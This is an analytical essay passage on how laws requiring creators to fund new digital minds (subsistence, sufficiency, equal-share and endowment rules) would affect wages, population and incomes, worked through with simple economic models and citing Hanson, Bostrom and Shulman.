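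The public might also pay part of new minds' running costs. Suppose a government taxes the owners to give every mind 0.5 a year, and the law counts this stipend towards a new mind's running cost. With 10,000 minds, the stipend takes 5,000, half of the owners' income, and each mind has 1.5. But a new mind can now survive on a wage below 1, so copying resumes until there are 40,000 minds and the wage has fallen to 0.5. The stipend then takes all of the owners' income, and each mind again lives on 1, although no owner wanted a larger population.

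Shulman and Bostrom warn that Malthusian growth would make claims on public transfers "effectively insatiable". In the model, a small change in the law prevents this. If the stipend doesn't count as cover and nobody pays for top-ups, the population stays at 10,000 and each mind keeps its 1.5. A rule that requires creators to cover the running cost can therefore protect a public safety net, as long as payments from the safety net don't count toward meeting the rule.

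### A mind whose skills go out of date

A subsistence-only rule is meant to prevent the creation of minds that would soon be short of money and lose their hardware. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as covering a mind's running cost, and the wages-only version can fail when wages are uncertain. Suppose a new kind of copy costs 1 a year to run and has a one in ten chance of earning 20 a year, but otherwise earns nothing. Its expected wage is 2, twice its running cost, so the rule permits it, yet nine out of ten such copies would be unable to pay for their hardware.

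Hanson describes gambles of this kind and expects selection to favour minds that aren't bothered by losing them. He suggests that some copies would see being shut down as little worse than having been too drunk to remember a party. Such copies might not want the law's protection, but others would.

A harder case is a mind that can support itself at first but later becomes obsolete. Shulman and Bostrom expect this to be common, because a hardware owner can delete an old mind and immediately replace it with a fully trained copy of the newest edition. They describe such minds as psychologically mature but chronologically young, and able to live for a long time if someone paid for it. They argue that if dying young is a serious deprivation, these minds could have an especially strong claim to life-extending resources.

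A mind might cost 1 a year to run and earn 1 in its first year, but only 0.4 a year after that because a better edition has come out. Its creator complies with the wages-only version of the law if that version requires projected wages to cover costs for only one year. In the second year the mind is 0.6 short and has no savings from the first, so its host shuts it down.

A longer forecast would help in some cases. If expected wages had to cover ten years of running costs, the mind would need to earn 6.4 in its first year to cover the shortfall in the other nine, ignoring interest. A creator who foresaw the new edition could not legally make a copy that earned less. But such forecasts are hard to check, and a mind whose skills unexpectedly lost their value would still be shut down.

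Under the top-up version, the creator owes the mind 0.6 a year from the second year onwards, for as long as it runs. John Stuart Mill defended enforcing a similar duty in *On Liberty* (1859), where he thought it "no tyranny" to make a man support his children, by compulsory labour if nothing else worked.

An obligation is of little use, however, if the creator has no money to meet it. A creator from the same lineage may have the same skills as her copy and become obsolete at the same time. Setting aside money for the shortfall she expected when she made the copy would not be enough either, because she may have expected none.

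To secure the promise even if the wage fell to zero, she would need a reserve that yields 1 a year. The capital-only version requires the same amount of capital, but here she would keep any income from the reserve that the mind didn't need. If the law required such reserves, the owners' income could back at most 10,000 minds, and each would have only its wage of 1 to live on while it could still work.

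The capital-only version passes the test most easily. An obsolete mind loses its wage but still receives 1 a year from its endowment, so it can keep running without working. *Superintelligence 18*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his description of humans in a similar position, most of whom might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". An endowed mind would be just as exposed to rising prices as those humans. If more expensive energy raised its running cost to 1.1, a fixed payment of 1 would no longer be enough.

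Keeping obsolete minds running also leaves room for fewer new ones. Suppose that at any time half of all minds are obsolete and earn nothing. The income from land and energy sites can then support only 5,000 endowments, half as many as before. The 2,500 minds still at work would each earn a wage of 2 and have 3 in total, while the 2,500 obsolete minds would each live on their endowment of 1. Under free copying, the obsolete minds' hardware would already be running the new edition.

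Being shut down need not be permanent. Hanson expects emulations to keep backups, and storing a mind should cost much less than running it. A law could at least require creators to pay for storage, but a stored mind experiences nothing, and it would stay stored until someone was willing to pay to run it again.

### Freedom to create and other minds' wages

The main argument for requiring creators to fund no more than a mind's running cost is that they should be free to make any mind whose life they can fund and which would accept that life, even if its income would be low. Hanson says that people who make many copies of themselves show by doing so that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compares them to parents, who accept the expense of children instead of a rich life of leisure. *dont enslave digital minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, criticises people who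 see little value in Malthusian minds and want strong limits on reproduction.

An emulation has better evidence than a human parent about whether her offspring would accept its life, because the copy starts with her values. But she doesn't have to live on the copy's income.

Acceptance can also be a poor guide to whether a life is good. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that AIs able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they don't consider informed consent a reliable safeguard, because a creator could engineer a mind to consent, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. In their view, a mind's expected approval doesn't justify making it if its life will probably go badly. A subsistence-only rule can't exclude such a mind, because it only concerns money.

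Even if every new mind were glad to exist, creating it would still affect existing minds that had no say in the decision. At 2,500 minds the wage is 2. One more mind adds about 2 to output and receives 2 in wages, so it doesn't make the economy poorer. But it also lowers everyone else's wage by about 0.0004. This shifts a total of about 1 a year from the 2,500 existing workers to the owners.

For the original 100 minds, these small losses add up to the fall in the wage from 10 to 1.

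Ordinary competition imposes losses too, and societies usually allow it. *On Liberty* gives as examples an overcrowded profession and a competitive examination, where one person's success disappoints others. Mill held that the losers have no right to be spared this disappointment unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A defender of free creation can say the same about a contract lawyer who loses her clients to a cheaper copy.

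The comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone who fails an examination can try another career, but if copies fill every trade, wages fall in all of them, and a mind with no savings may be shut down.

Top-ups make this worse, because a mind whose creator adds 0.5 a year can work for a wage of 0.5, which is too low for anyone who depends on wages alone to survive. Those who depend on wages alone could include minds that existed before the law, minds whose creators have gone bankrupt, and humans without property. All of them could lose their livelihoods to newcomers whose creators had followed the rule.

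Mill allowed that harm to others can justify interference, though he denied that it always does. Bostrom and colleagues go further and call a right to unlimited reproduction "hardly defensible" where Malthusian concerns are serious. They would rather make creators meet conditions than risk vast numbers of minds that work as hard as possible, receive only what their labour requires, and are ended once they are no longer profitable.

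Hanson would prefer that governments tax emulations and their copies to compensate those who lose out, rather than forbid copying. He concedes in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

In the model, a tax on the owners would match the losses more closely. Making up the lost wages of the original 100 minds would cost 900 a year, and the owners have gained 9,000. But most of the later minds also started at wages above 1 that then fell. Compensating every mind for the drop since its own creation would take the full 9,000, leaving the owners no better off than when there were 100 minds.

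A subsistence-only rule doesn't require any such payment, because it covers only the new mind's finances. The wage effect counts most against the version with top-ups, because owners can pay for newcomers that drive the wage below running cost. It counts least against the capital-only version, where an endowed mind can lose its whole wage and still pay for its hardware.

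## Whether a sufficiency rule keeps incomes above subsistence

Even under the strictest subsistence-only rule, a mind whose skills go out of date can cover only its running cost. A sufficiency rule would guarantee it more. Several writers have proposed similar rules, but none has said how high the guaranteed income should be.

### The proposals

Bostrom and colleagues start from child support in developed countries, where people may have as many children as they can and the state provides for any whose parents don't. They think this system would quickly collapse if parents could make any number of digital children and some were always keener to do so than others. Societies would then have to choose between population controls and vast numbers of minds kept at the minimum. Bostrom and colleagues prefer controls, especially if the most productive workers turn out to have few good feelings.

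In a footnote, they say the endowment must guarantee "an adequate quality of life", but they add an exception. While the world economy kept growing, society could allow occasional "free" progeny, apparently meaning minds created without an endowment. The proposal therefore combines an income floor with a quota on free progeny, set so that the population never grows faster than the economy.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a reactor that makes babies from garden debris, and suggest reproductive permits allocated by quota as an alternative to the bond. They use the reactor to test whether such limits are fair. If humans would accept the limits for themselves in that situation, it may also be acceptable to apply them to digital minds, which really could multiply that fast.

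In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described a similar floor. He thought people who saw copying erode their basic income might respond with "child slash AI welfare laws", which would require anyone who had a child to give it a minimum quantity of resources.

Human parents usually look after their children without a law requiring it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that firms and states that make minds for profit may lack parental instincts and sympathies, and call for regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have "adequately good lives".

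### A floor of twice running cost

Suppose the law sets the floor at 2, twice running cost, and counts both wages and top-ups from the creator towards it. As before, N minds produce 200√N and each earns a wage of 100/√N. Assume that creators everywhere comply, which Bostrom and colleagues say would take global coordination.

A creator who wants a profit will make a copy only while the wage is at least 2, because she would have to make up any shortfall herself. Copying stops when

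100/√N = 2, so √N = 50 and N = 2,500.

Owners who want as many minds as possible will continue past that point. They must then pay each mind the difference between its wage and 2, which comes to 2N − 100√N in total. Their own income is 100√N, so their money runs out when

2N − 100√N = 100√N, so √N = 100 and N = 10,000.

The wage is then 1 and each mind receives a top-up of 1. Every mind has an income of 2 in both cases, so the floor holds.

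| Floor | Minds if creators seek profit | Minds if owners spend everything on top-ups | Income of each mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (subsistence only) | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 625 | 2,500 | 4 |

Doubling the floor cuts the population to a quarter. When creators seek profit, raising the floor from 1 to 2 also reduces the owners' income from 10,000 to 5,000, because fewer minds work on their land. Total wages fall by the same amount but are shared among a quarter as many minds. The owners would therefore have a strong reason to oppose the rule.

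If the law counted only capital, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, incomes would be higher still. Owners who spent all their income on endowments that pay 2 a year could provide for 2,500 minds. Each mind would also keep its wage of 2, so its total income would be 4.

The floor does less for minds that existed before the law. In the LessWrong thread *niknoble's Shortform*, one commenter argues that if creators must provide for the new minds they make, only the creators' own "pieces of the pie shrink". Another comment asks whether a trillion newcomers who paid their own way wouldn't still make it harder to rent an apartment.

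The model supports this worry. If the owners top up only the minds they create, the 100 original minds' wage falls from 10 to about 1 with no compensation, leaving them poorer than the newcomers. Extending the guarantee to them would cost only about 100 a year, so a law could easily cover everyone, but it would have to include the original minds explicitly.

### Where the gains from growth go

The floor holds when productivity rises, but the minds don't get any richer. Suppose creators seek profit and the population has settled at 2,500. An invention then doubles productivity, so the wage becomes 200/√N and jumps from 2 to 4. A copy can now earn twice the floor, so creators make more until

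200/√N = 2, so √N = 100 and N = 10,000.

The population has quadrupled and each mind's income is back at 2. If productivity doubled ten times, there would be about 2.6 billion minds, still living on 2 each. The same happens if owners pay for top-ups, except that the population rises from 10,000 to 40,000.

A fixed floor therefore produces a Malthusian equilibrium at a higher income. It has the effect that Ricardo hoped a taste for comforts would have on English labourers. Population growth stops sooner, and everyone lives better than they would at subsistence, but later gains in output increase the population rather than income per head.

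The obvious remedy is to raise the floor as the economy grows. If the floor doubles to 4 when productivity doubles, the population stays at 2,500 and each mind's income doubles. If the floor rises by 41 percent, to 2.83, the population doubles to 5,000. Lawmakers could divide the gains between higher incomes and a larger population in any proportion.

The effect of a sufficiency rule depends on what the floor is tied to. In this model, a floor set at half of average income would do nothing to stop copying. Average income is 200/√N and the wage is always half of that, so a new copy always earns exactly the required amount. Each copy lowers the average, which lowers the floor for the next one. Copying would continue to 10,000 minds, where average income is 2 and the floor is 1. The floor has to be tied to something that copying doesn't lower, such as output per unit of land and labour combined.

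A quota limits numbers directly. Under the limit that Bostrom and colleagues suggest for free progeny, the population may grow as fast as the economy. Starting from 2,500 minds, doubling productivity would again allow 10,000, because output would also quadruple, from 10,000 to 40,000. The result is the same as with a fixed floor of 2. To raise incomes, a government would have to hold population growth below economic growth.

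| Rule after productivity doubles | Minds | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Floor stays at 2 | 10,000 | 2.00 |
| Floor rises to 2.83 | 5,000 | 2.83 |
| Floor rises to 4 | 2,500 | 4.00 |
| Population may grow as fast as output | 10,000 | 2.00 |
| Population may grow half as fast as output | about 3,970 | 3.17 |

The table assumes that creators use the whole quota and that all the rules start from 2,500 minds. The wage a quota preserves depends heavily on the population when it starts. If a government introduced a quota when there were 100 minds, and let the population grow as fast as output, it would preserve a wage of 10, but if it waited until free copying had produced 10,000 minds, it would preserve a wage of 1. Digital populations could grow very quickly, so a short delay might decide which wage the quota preserved. A floor introduced late would at least prevent further copying until the wage had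 risen above it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger, which would take about six doublings, 5 percent of its output would pay every human $40,000 a year. But if the number of recipients grew by the same factor as the economy, the same 5 percent would pay each of them only about $530 to $800 a year.

A quota also doesn't assure anyone an income. Suppose a bad year cuts productivity by 10 percent when there are 2,500 minds. The wage falls to 1.8, and a quota can only stop new minds from lowering it further. Under a floor that creators have to honour, the existing minds would be owed a total of 500, which the owners could pay from their remaining income of 4,500.

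Permits could become valuable too. If a quota held the wage at 4, a copy would earn 3 more than its running cost, and creators would bid up to 3 a year for permission to make one. A creator who could pass the permit's cost on to her copy might leave it with an income of only 1. A quota therefore works best alongside a floor, as in the footnote by Bostrom and colleagues, though they don't say what would support the free progeny.

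Indexed floors and tight quotas restrict freedom more than a low fixed floor does, so the objection on those grounds is stronger. Shulman told Patel that it could infringe on autonomy to forbid creating a mind with a standard of living far better than ours merely because it would lower the average. After ten doublings of productivity, a fully indexed floor would have risen from 2 to 2,048. The law would then forbid creating a mind with an income a thousand times its running cost, even if its creator could pay for it and the mind would be glad to exist.

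Hanson objects for a different reason. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that modern culture is drifting into dysfunction because selection pressures are too weak, and that competition among digital minds could correct this. He worries that strong limits on reproduction would remove this selection pressure. A fixed floor would not remove it, since lineages that could afford more endowments would still grow faster. A rule that kept the population constant would weaken it more, though lineages could still compete for places that opened up.

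### What an endowment costs

So far we have treated the floor as a yearly payment. If the creator must instead provide it as capital, a permanent income of m a year requires capital of m/r, where r is the yearly return. At a 5 percent return, an income of 2 a year requires capital of 40, or 20 years' income.

The return could be much higher in an economy of digital minds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain that, in macroeconomic theories generally, real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. Hanson expected enormous growth. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, quoted in Econlib (2008), says that if machine intelligence sped up growth as much as farming and industry did, the economy would grow 60 to 250 times faster and double in "a week to a month" instead of about 15 years. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three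 months.

As we have seen, monthly doubling is hard to believe. But it shows how far growth can change the price of an endowment. Suppose the return on capital equals the growth rate of the economy:

| Economy doubles every | Cost of a permanent income | Cost of a floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | about 22 years' income | 43 |
| year | about 17 months' income | 2.9 |
| month | about six weeks' income | 0.24 |
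| week | about ten days' income | 0.06 |

The same rule that makes creation a major expense at today's returns would hardly matter during a boom. A mind that earns 2, spends 1 on running costs and invests the rest would need about 22 years to endow a copy with an income of 2 at a return of 5 percent, but only about seven weeks in an economy that doubles monthly. A government that wanted the endowment to limit the number of minds would have to keep raising it as returns rose.

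Growth this fast could not last. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson accepts that raw materials and land on Earth would eventually run out, but he thinks there would be enormous room for growth first.

He had described the change in returns earlier, in a 1998 paper whose abstract appears in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. The world's wealth limits how much people can invest during fast growth, while people's impatience for their money limits the rate of return during slow growth. If emulations were about as impatient as humans, returns would fall back to about their present level when the boom ended.

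An endowment of 0.24 would then pay 0.012 a year at 5 percent, less than 1 percent of the income its creator promised. If the mind spent the capital instead, it could cover its running cost for about three months. The capital would not have grown during the boom, because the mind spent everything it earned.

The scarcity of land and energy that slows growth also drives wages down, so a mind could lose most of its endowment income just as its wage was approaching its running cost. Many other minds would be in the same position, because cheap endowments would have let creators make so many of them.

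A creator who knew when the boom would end could protect her copy by investing extra money at the start. The endowment would need to be worth 40 when growth slowed in order to keep paying 2 a year at a 5 percent return. If the slowdown was a year away, the extra money would double twelve times first, and the whole endowment would cost only 0.25 instead of 0.24. It would cost 0.86 if the slowdown was six months away and about 20 if it was a month away.

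Nobody is likely to know when the slowdown will come, so lawmakers would have to decide how early a slowdown creators should prepare for. They could require every endowment to be large enough at ordinary returns, which would mean an endowment of 40 even during the boom. This would be safe, but a creator would have to set aside more than 160 times the boom-time price. Alternatively, lawmakers could let creators start with less and require each mind to reinvest part of its income until its endowment reached 40. Minds created shortly before the slowdown would still be at risk.

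Land would be a better asset than a fund that paid the going return. In the model, when productivity doubles and the profit-led population rises from 2,500 to 10,000, the owners' income rises from 5,000 to 20,000, so a share of the land that paid 2 a year would pay 8. An endowment of land would rise with productivity without a separate index, although each new creator would have to pay more for it.

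### Deciding what counts as sufficient

A law could set the floor as a multiple of running cost or as a fixed quantity of goods. The choice matters when hardware gets cheaper. If running cost halves from 1 to 0.5, a floor of twice running cost falls from 2 to 1, so creators can make copies until there are 10,000 minds earning 1 each. A floor fixed at 2 keeps the population at 2,500, and each mind then earns four times what it needs to survive.

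A fixed amount is harder to justify when minds have very different needs. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so a human needs 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. If the law gave every new mind enough for a human to live on, nobody in the model would make any copies for profit, because the first mind would earn only 100, less than the 120 it would have to receive. If the law instead adjusted the floor to each mind's needs, creators would have a reason to choose the kinds of mind that need least.

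Speed also complicates the comparison. Slowing an emulation saves computing power but not memory, so it saves much money only until memory becomes the main cost (AI Impacts, *Time flies when robots rule the earth*).

Suppose that running a mind at human speed costs 0.9 a year for computing and 0.1 for memory, and that the memory cost is the same at any speed. At a tenth of human speed, the total is only 0.19, so an income floor set at twice the running cost would be 0.38. A creator could meet that floor cheaply by running her copy so slowly that it experienced one year of life in every ten. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum speed. Or it could give each mind a fixed income and let the mind choose its own speed. A mind that spent an entire income of 2 on speed could run slightly faster than twice human speed.

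Very fast minds raise the opposite problem. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, and argue that how much a mind gains from a longer life depends on the time it experiences. A mind at a thousand times human speed that received 2 a year would have only 0.002 for each year it experienced. It could slow down to make the money last, but it might then be too slow to do its job or keep up with its friends.

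A floor that was the same for minds of every size would encourage creators to put their resources into a few large minds rather than many small, simple ones. A floor proportional to size would remove that incentive, but it assumes that a mind's needs grow in proportion to its hardware. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether welfare grows faster or slower than the cost of building a larger mind.

If a sufficiency rule tested whether a mind is satisfied instead of how much money it has, the mind's creator could influence the result. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could make a mind whose preferences were trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars or wanting someone to press a particular red button once. Such a mind would pass the test on an income of 1, so the rule would allow as many copies as a subsistence-only rule.

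An income floor avoids that loophole, but like a subsistence-only rule, it concerns only money. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to cover minds whose lives would be bad because of their "inherent constitution" as well as those whose creators would treat them badly. A regulator would therefore have to examine both how a mind was built and how much money its creator had set aside.

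## Whether an equal-share rule does better

A sufficiency rule has to name an amount, and minds that differ in speed, size and needs make any amount hard to defend. An equal share seems to avoid this difficulty, because a new mind only has to get as much as everyone else. But "an equal share" can mean at least three things:

- With a common pool, a public fund pays every mind the same amount, and a new mind draws on it as soon as it exists.
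- With splitting, a creator gives her copy half of what she owns.
- With an average-share rule, a creator may make a copy only if she and the copy both end up with at least the average holding.

These lead to very different populations. To compare them, we measure property by its annual income and again set running cost to 1.

### A common pool

Suppose a public fund pays out 100,000 a year to 1,000 minds, so each receives 100. If one of them makes a copy of itself, the fund pays each of the 1,001 claimants about 99.9. The other 999 minds lose about 0.1 each, which few would notice. Together, those losses nearly double the copying lineage's income, from 100 to about 199.8, while its running cost rises by only 1.

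Every other mind can also profit by copying itself, so copying continues until each share falls to the running cost, which happens at 100,000 minds. A bigger fund doesn't help for long, since a fund that paid out 200,000 would end up supporting 200,000 minds on 1 each.

The creator could still gain from making a copy, even though the extra payments go to the copy. The copy starts with her values and memories, so she could decide in advance that it will pass half its payments back to her. Her own income would then rise from 100 to about 150.

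An equal-share rule doesn't protect minds that choose not to copy themselves from those that do. Suppose 999 minds never copy themselves, and one lineage adds members as long as each brings in more than it costs to run. That lineage stops at about 9,000 members, by which point every mind's share has fallen from 100 to 10. A lineage that wanted as many members as possible would continue to about 99,000 and leave every mind with 1. One lineage in a thousand that is eager to copy is therefore enough to cause the kind of collapse that Bostrom and colleagues expect of state child support. Critics of English poor relief made a similar complaint about human parents.

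As with wages, shares fall less when only a few lineages compete. With two equal lineages, copying stops at 50,000 minds, each with a share of 2. With ten, it stops at 90,000 minds, each with a share of 1.11.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the point to a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs. In their energy example, a human needs 120 times as much as a digital mind. If 500 humans shared the fund, each would get 200 units and need 120. Adding just 334 digital minds would push the share below 120, and copying would continue long after that.

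If a government abandoned equal shares and spent the money wherever it bought the most years of life, humans would do even worse, because a payment of 1 would run a digital mind for a year but keep a human alive for only three days. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that society would have to favour humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, or restrict copying in ways that would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans.

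*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that paying humans more need not be unjust. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. If the fund paid everyone the same multiple of their needs, the 500 humans could live on it until there were 40,000 digital minds, at which point the money would exactly cover everyone's needs.

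That is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't stop the dilution. The humans end up on a bare subsistence income instead of starving. The post also criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for offering little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep than humans. If a human and a digital mind each cost 120, copying would stop at 833 recipients, and the humans would still have nothing to spare.

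A one-off grant has the same weakness as a yearly payment. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal that the government buy each citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at the age of 18, as insurance against falling wages. A human must be raised for 18 years before receiving the shares, but a copy of an adult is already an adult when it is made. Even if the law required each copy to experience 18 years first, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would qualify in under a week.

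A common pool can also make copying pay where it otherwise wouldn't. In the earlier model, free copying stopped at 10,000 minds because a copy brought in only its wage. If a public fund owned all the land and energy sites and divided the rent equally, a copy would bring in a wage of 100/√N and an equal amount of rent. Copying would then continue until

200/√N = 1, so √N = 200 and N = 40,000.

That is the most minds this economy can support.

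### Splitting the creator's wealth

According to *Superintelligence 17*, which summarises part of Bostrom's book, the growth in numbers that a common pool causes "can be avoided by offspring receiving resources from their parents' purses". In the chapter itself, Bostrom says only that private property might give partial protection. He imagines clans that start with different amounts of property and make their own choices about saving and reproduction. Some spend what they have and join the poor. Others invest but reproduce without limit until their members live at subsistence. A third group lets its numbers grow more slowly than its capital, and its members get richer.

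The simplest way to fund a copy from its creator's income is to split that income equally between them. A creator with an income of 1,024 units a year makes a copy, and each has 512. If both make copies, four minds have 256 each. After ten rounds there are 1,024 minds with 1 unit each, just enough to run on. The rule sets no minimum share, so it would still allow an eleventh round, which would leave each mind with 0.5.

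The result is less extreme if only the original mind makes copies. Ten rounds then produce ten copies instead of 1,023. The original is left with 1, but her first copy still has 512 and her second has 256.

Meanwhile, a neighbour who started with 1,024 and made no copies still has 1,024. When endowments are split, copying dilutes only the shares of the lineage that does it, whereas with a common pool it dilutes everyone's. France imposed a similar rule on families in 1793, when it required parents to divide their estates equally among their children.

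But protecting cautious lineages does little for the typical mind. Imagine two minds that each own property paying 100 a year. Both lineages live on their wages and reinvest everything else at 5 percent, so their property doubles about every 14 years. One lineage doubles its numbers every 28 years and the other every seven. After 56 years:

| | Slow-growing lineage | Fast-growing lineage |
|---|---|---|
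| Members | 4 | 256 |
| Income from all its property | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Property income per member | 400 | 6.25 |

The slow-growing lineage has done very well, but 256 of the 260 minds each have only a sixteenth of the property income their founder had.

Those 256 minds didn't choose how often their ancestors made copies, so there is a strong case for helping them. Bostrom warns that taking wealth from rich clans to help them would bring everyone closer to subsistence. In the extreme case, all minds would be equally poor. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* makes the same point about continually redistributing away from groups that restrict their fertility. Another commenter adds that capital per individual might fall so low that nobody could afford to invest in difficult research. So splitting protects the slow-growing lineage only if the government refuses to make it support the fast-growing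 one.

An equal-share rule also doesn't restrain a creator who owns nothing, because she has no wealth to split with a copy. She may make a copy whenever its wage would cover its running cost, and wages then fall just as they do under free copying.

An equal start wouldn't prevent this. Suppose 100 original minds each own 1 percent of the land in the earlier model. A lineage gets 1 percent of the rent however many members it has, so a copy adds only its wage. If lineages make copies as long as the wage covers the running cost, they stop at 10,000 minds in total. Each mind then gets a wage of 1 and rent of 1. This is twice what it would get under a common pool, but only because the original minds all started with land.

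Splitting works better for votes than for wealth, because a mind can survive with 1/1,024 of a vote but not with 1/1,024 of its running cost. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share her voting power with her copies. Bostrom and colleagues describe a system in which a new mind's voting rights come out of its creator's, so that each clan's total stays constant. Making copies would then give nobody more political influence, however fast their clan grew.

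However, a small vote gives little protection. If the two founders in the example had one vote each, the four members of the slow-growing lineage would have as much say as the other 256 minds combined, including on whether to redistribute.

### Requiring the average

An average-share rule sets a floor that depends on what other minds have. That floor must protect the creator as well as the copy. If 20 minds hold 50 each and the law only requires a copy to receive the average, one mind can make a copy, give it 47.6 and keep 2.4. The copy can then make its own copy, give it 45.5 and keep 2.2. The law never stops this process, even though each round leaves another mind nearly destitute and lowers the average.

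If the creator must also keep at least the average, nobody may make a copy when everyone has the same amount. The first copy is illegal because a holding of 50 can't provide two shares of 47.6.

Unequal holdings give rich minds more room. Suppose that one mind holds 550 and nine others hold 50 each, which makes 1,000 in total, and that members of a lineage may share their property among themselves. If the rich lineage grows to n members, each can have 550/n, while the average across all minds is 1,000/(n + 9). The rule allows this as long as

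550/n ≥ 1,000/(n + 9), which means n ≤ 11.

When the lineage has 11 members, there are 20 minds in all, and each holds 50. The average has fallen from 100 to what the poorer minds had all along. Without sharing within the lineage, if the original mind gave each copy exactly the average and could take nothing back, she would have to stop after six copies.

The stopping point depends on how much the other nine minds have:

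| Holding of each of the other nine | Largest rich lineage | Total minds | Final holding per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 64 | 10 |
| 1 | 550 | 559 | 1 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | falls towards 0 |

When everyone outside the rich lineage has nothing, the average is always lower than what the lineage's members have, so the rule permits every copy they want to make.

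A single destitute mind can have the same effect. Suppose that nine minds hold 100 each and a tenth holds nothing. If they act separately, none of the nine may copy itself, because splitting its 100 would leave 50 each, below the new average of about 82. But if the law let the nine pool their property, they could add members indefinitely, because the tenth mind would always keep the average slightly below each member's share.

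An average-share rule therefore needs either an equal start or a separate floor. Lawmakers could set a fixed floor, as in a sufficiency rule, or freeze the average at its level when the law took effect. In the example with one holding of 550 and nine of 50, the frozen average would be 100, and the rich lineage would have to stop at five members with 110 each.

When all minds start with equal holdings, the equal-share rule is very strict. If growth doubles every holding, the average doubles too, so still nobody may copy. The gains go to existing minds, whereas under a fixed floor they go into a larger population. A mind can make a copy only when it has about twice as much as everyone else, perhaps because it invested well or inherited from a mind that had ended. Its copying doesn't reduce the others' property, although the copy still competes with them for work.

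The differences between the rules are large in the earlier model. The following table starts from 100 minds that own the land equally and assumes that lineages make every copy that pays and that the law allows:

| Rule | Minds | Wage | Rent per mind | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Splitting | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average share | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

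The average-share rule keeps incomes highest, but it forbids creating 9,900 minds that could have lived on twice their running cost. Shulman's objection to forbidding good lives because they would lower the average applies directly to this rule. An equal start would also be hard to arrange and harder to maintain, because a government would have to redistribute property before anyone made the first copy, and some minds would later lose what they had received. Those losses would let the others start copying again if they could pool their property.

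### Who should pay for a new claimant

Egalitarian philosophers have debated a similar problem about human children. If everyone should have an equal share, someone must provide each newborn's share. Eric Rakowski, Hillel Steiner, Paula Casal and Andrew Williams are among those who think parents should bear most or all of the cost. The usual argument is that having a child is a choice, and that if the distribution was fair beforehand, it would be unfair to shrink other people's shares to pay for that choice.

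Vallentyne (2002) argues in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* that parents have only two special duties. They owe their child a life worth living. They also owe it to other people to ensure that the child won't violate those people's rights or leave them worse off because equality then entitles them to less or requires more of them.

Under a common pool, these duties would stop a creator from gaining at the others' expense. In the example with 1,000 minds, adding one copy reduces the other 999 minds' shares by a total of 99.8 a year. If the creator had to make up that loss, she and the copy would have 100 between them, exactly as under splitting. But Vallentyne requires only a life worth living, and a digital mind might have that on its running cost alone. Making creators compensate the others would therefore protect other lineages without keeping the creator's own descendants above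 subsistence.

Philosophers on the other side regard children as a public good. They argue that people without children should help pay for them, because today's children will do the work and pay the taxes that support everyone in old age. Casal and Williams reply that justice may require parents to pay when their children burden others, but it need not require others to subsidise parents for the benefits their children bring.

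The public-good argument gives little support to an open-ended pool for digital minds. In the model, the owners gain from each new copy at existing workers' expense. So the argument at most justifies having the owners contribute, and only for as many new workers as are worth having.

Making creators support their copies from their own shares is harder to defend when they have nothing to give. Casal and Williams accept that justice to children may rule out taxing even parents who don't care how their choices affect others. A copy that receives half of very little is as blameless as those children. Other minds must then support it or let its host shut it down, and if they always support it, splitting becomes a common pool again. A law that checks a creator's means in advance avoids this choice by forbidding her to make a copy she can't provide for.

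## Debt, uncounted workers and rival jurisdictions

The rules compared so far work only if creators obey them and new minds keep what they receive. A creator may be able to take an endowment back through a debt. Employers may hire AI systems that no endowment rule covers, and firms may make their copies in a country without one.

### Copies that start out in debt

A copy with what Hanson calls a "negative initial endowment" starts out owing the price of its own hardware. The lender could be the original mind or anyone else, and might share the risk as in a joint investment. Hanson expects lenders to look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. If enough minds compete for these loans, much of a copy's wage can go to its lender.

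A copy can therefore live close to subsistence while wages are still high. Suppose the wage is 5 a year, a copy's running cost is 1, and several qualified minds would accept living on 1.2. A lender can choose among them and ask for 3.8 a year. If the wage then falls to 2, the copy can't pay both its lender and its running cost. A lender who instead took 95 percent of the copy's earnings above its running cost would also get 3.8 at first. After the fall, that lender would get 0.95 and the copy would keep 1.05.

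These debts are part of Hanson's argument that almost everyone could gain from copying. People who were never copied could own shares in the firms that lend to copies, and the repayments could more than replace their lost wages. A law limiting what lenders can collect would protect copies partly at those shareholders' expense.

### Income that creditors can't reach

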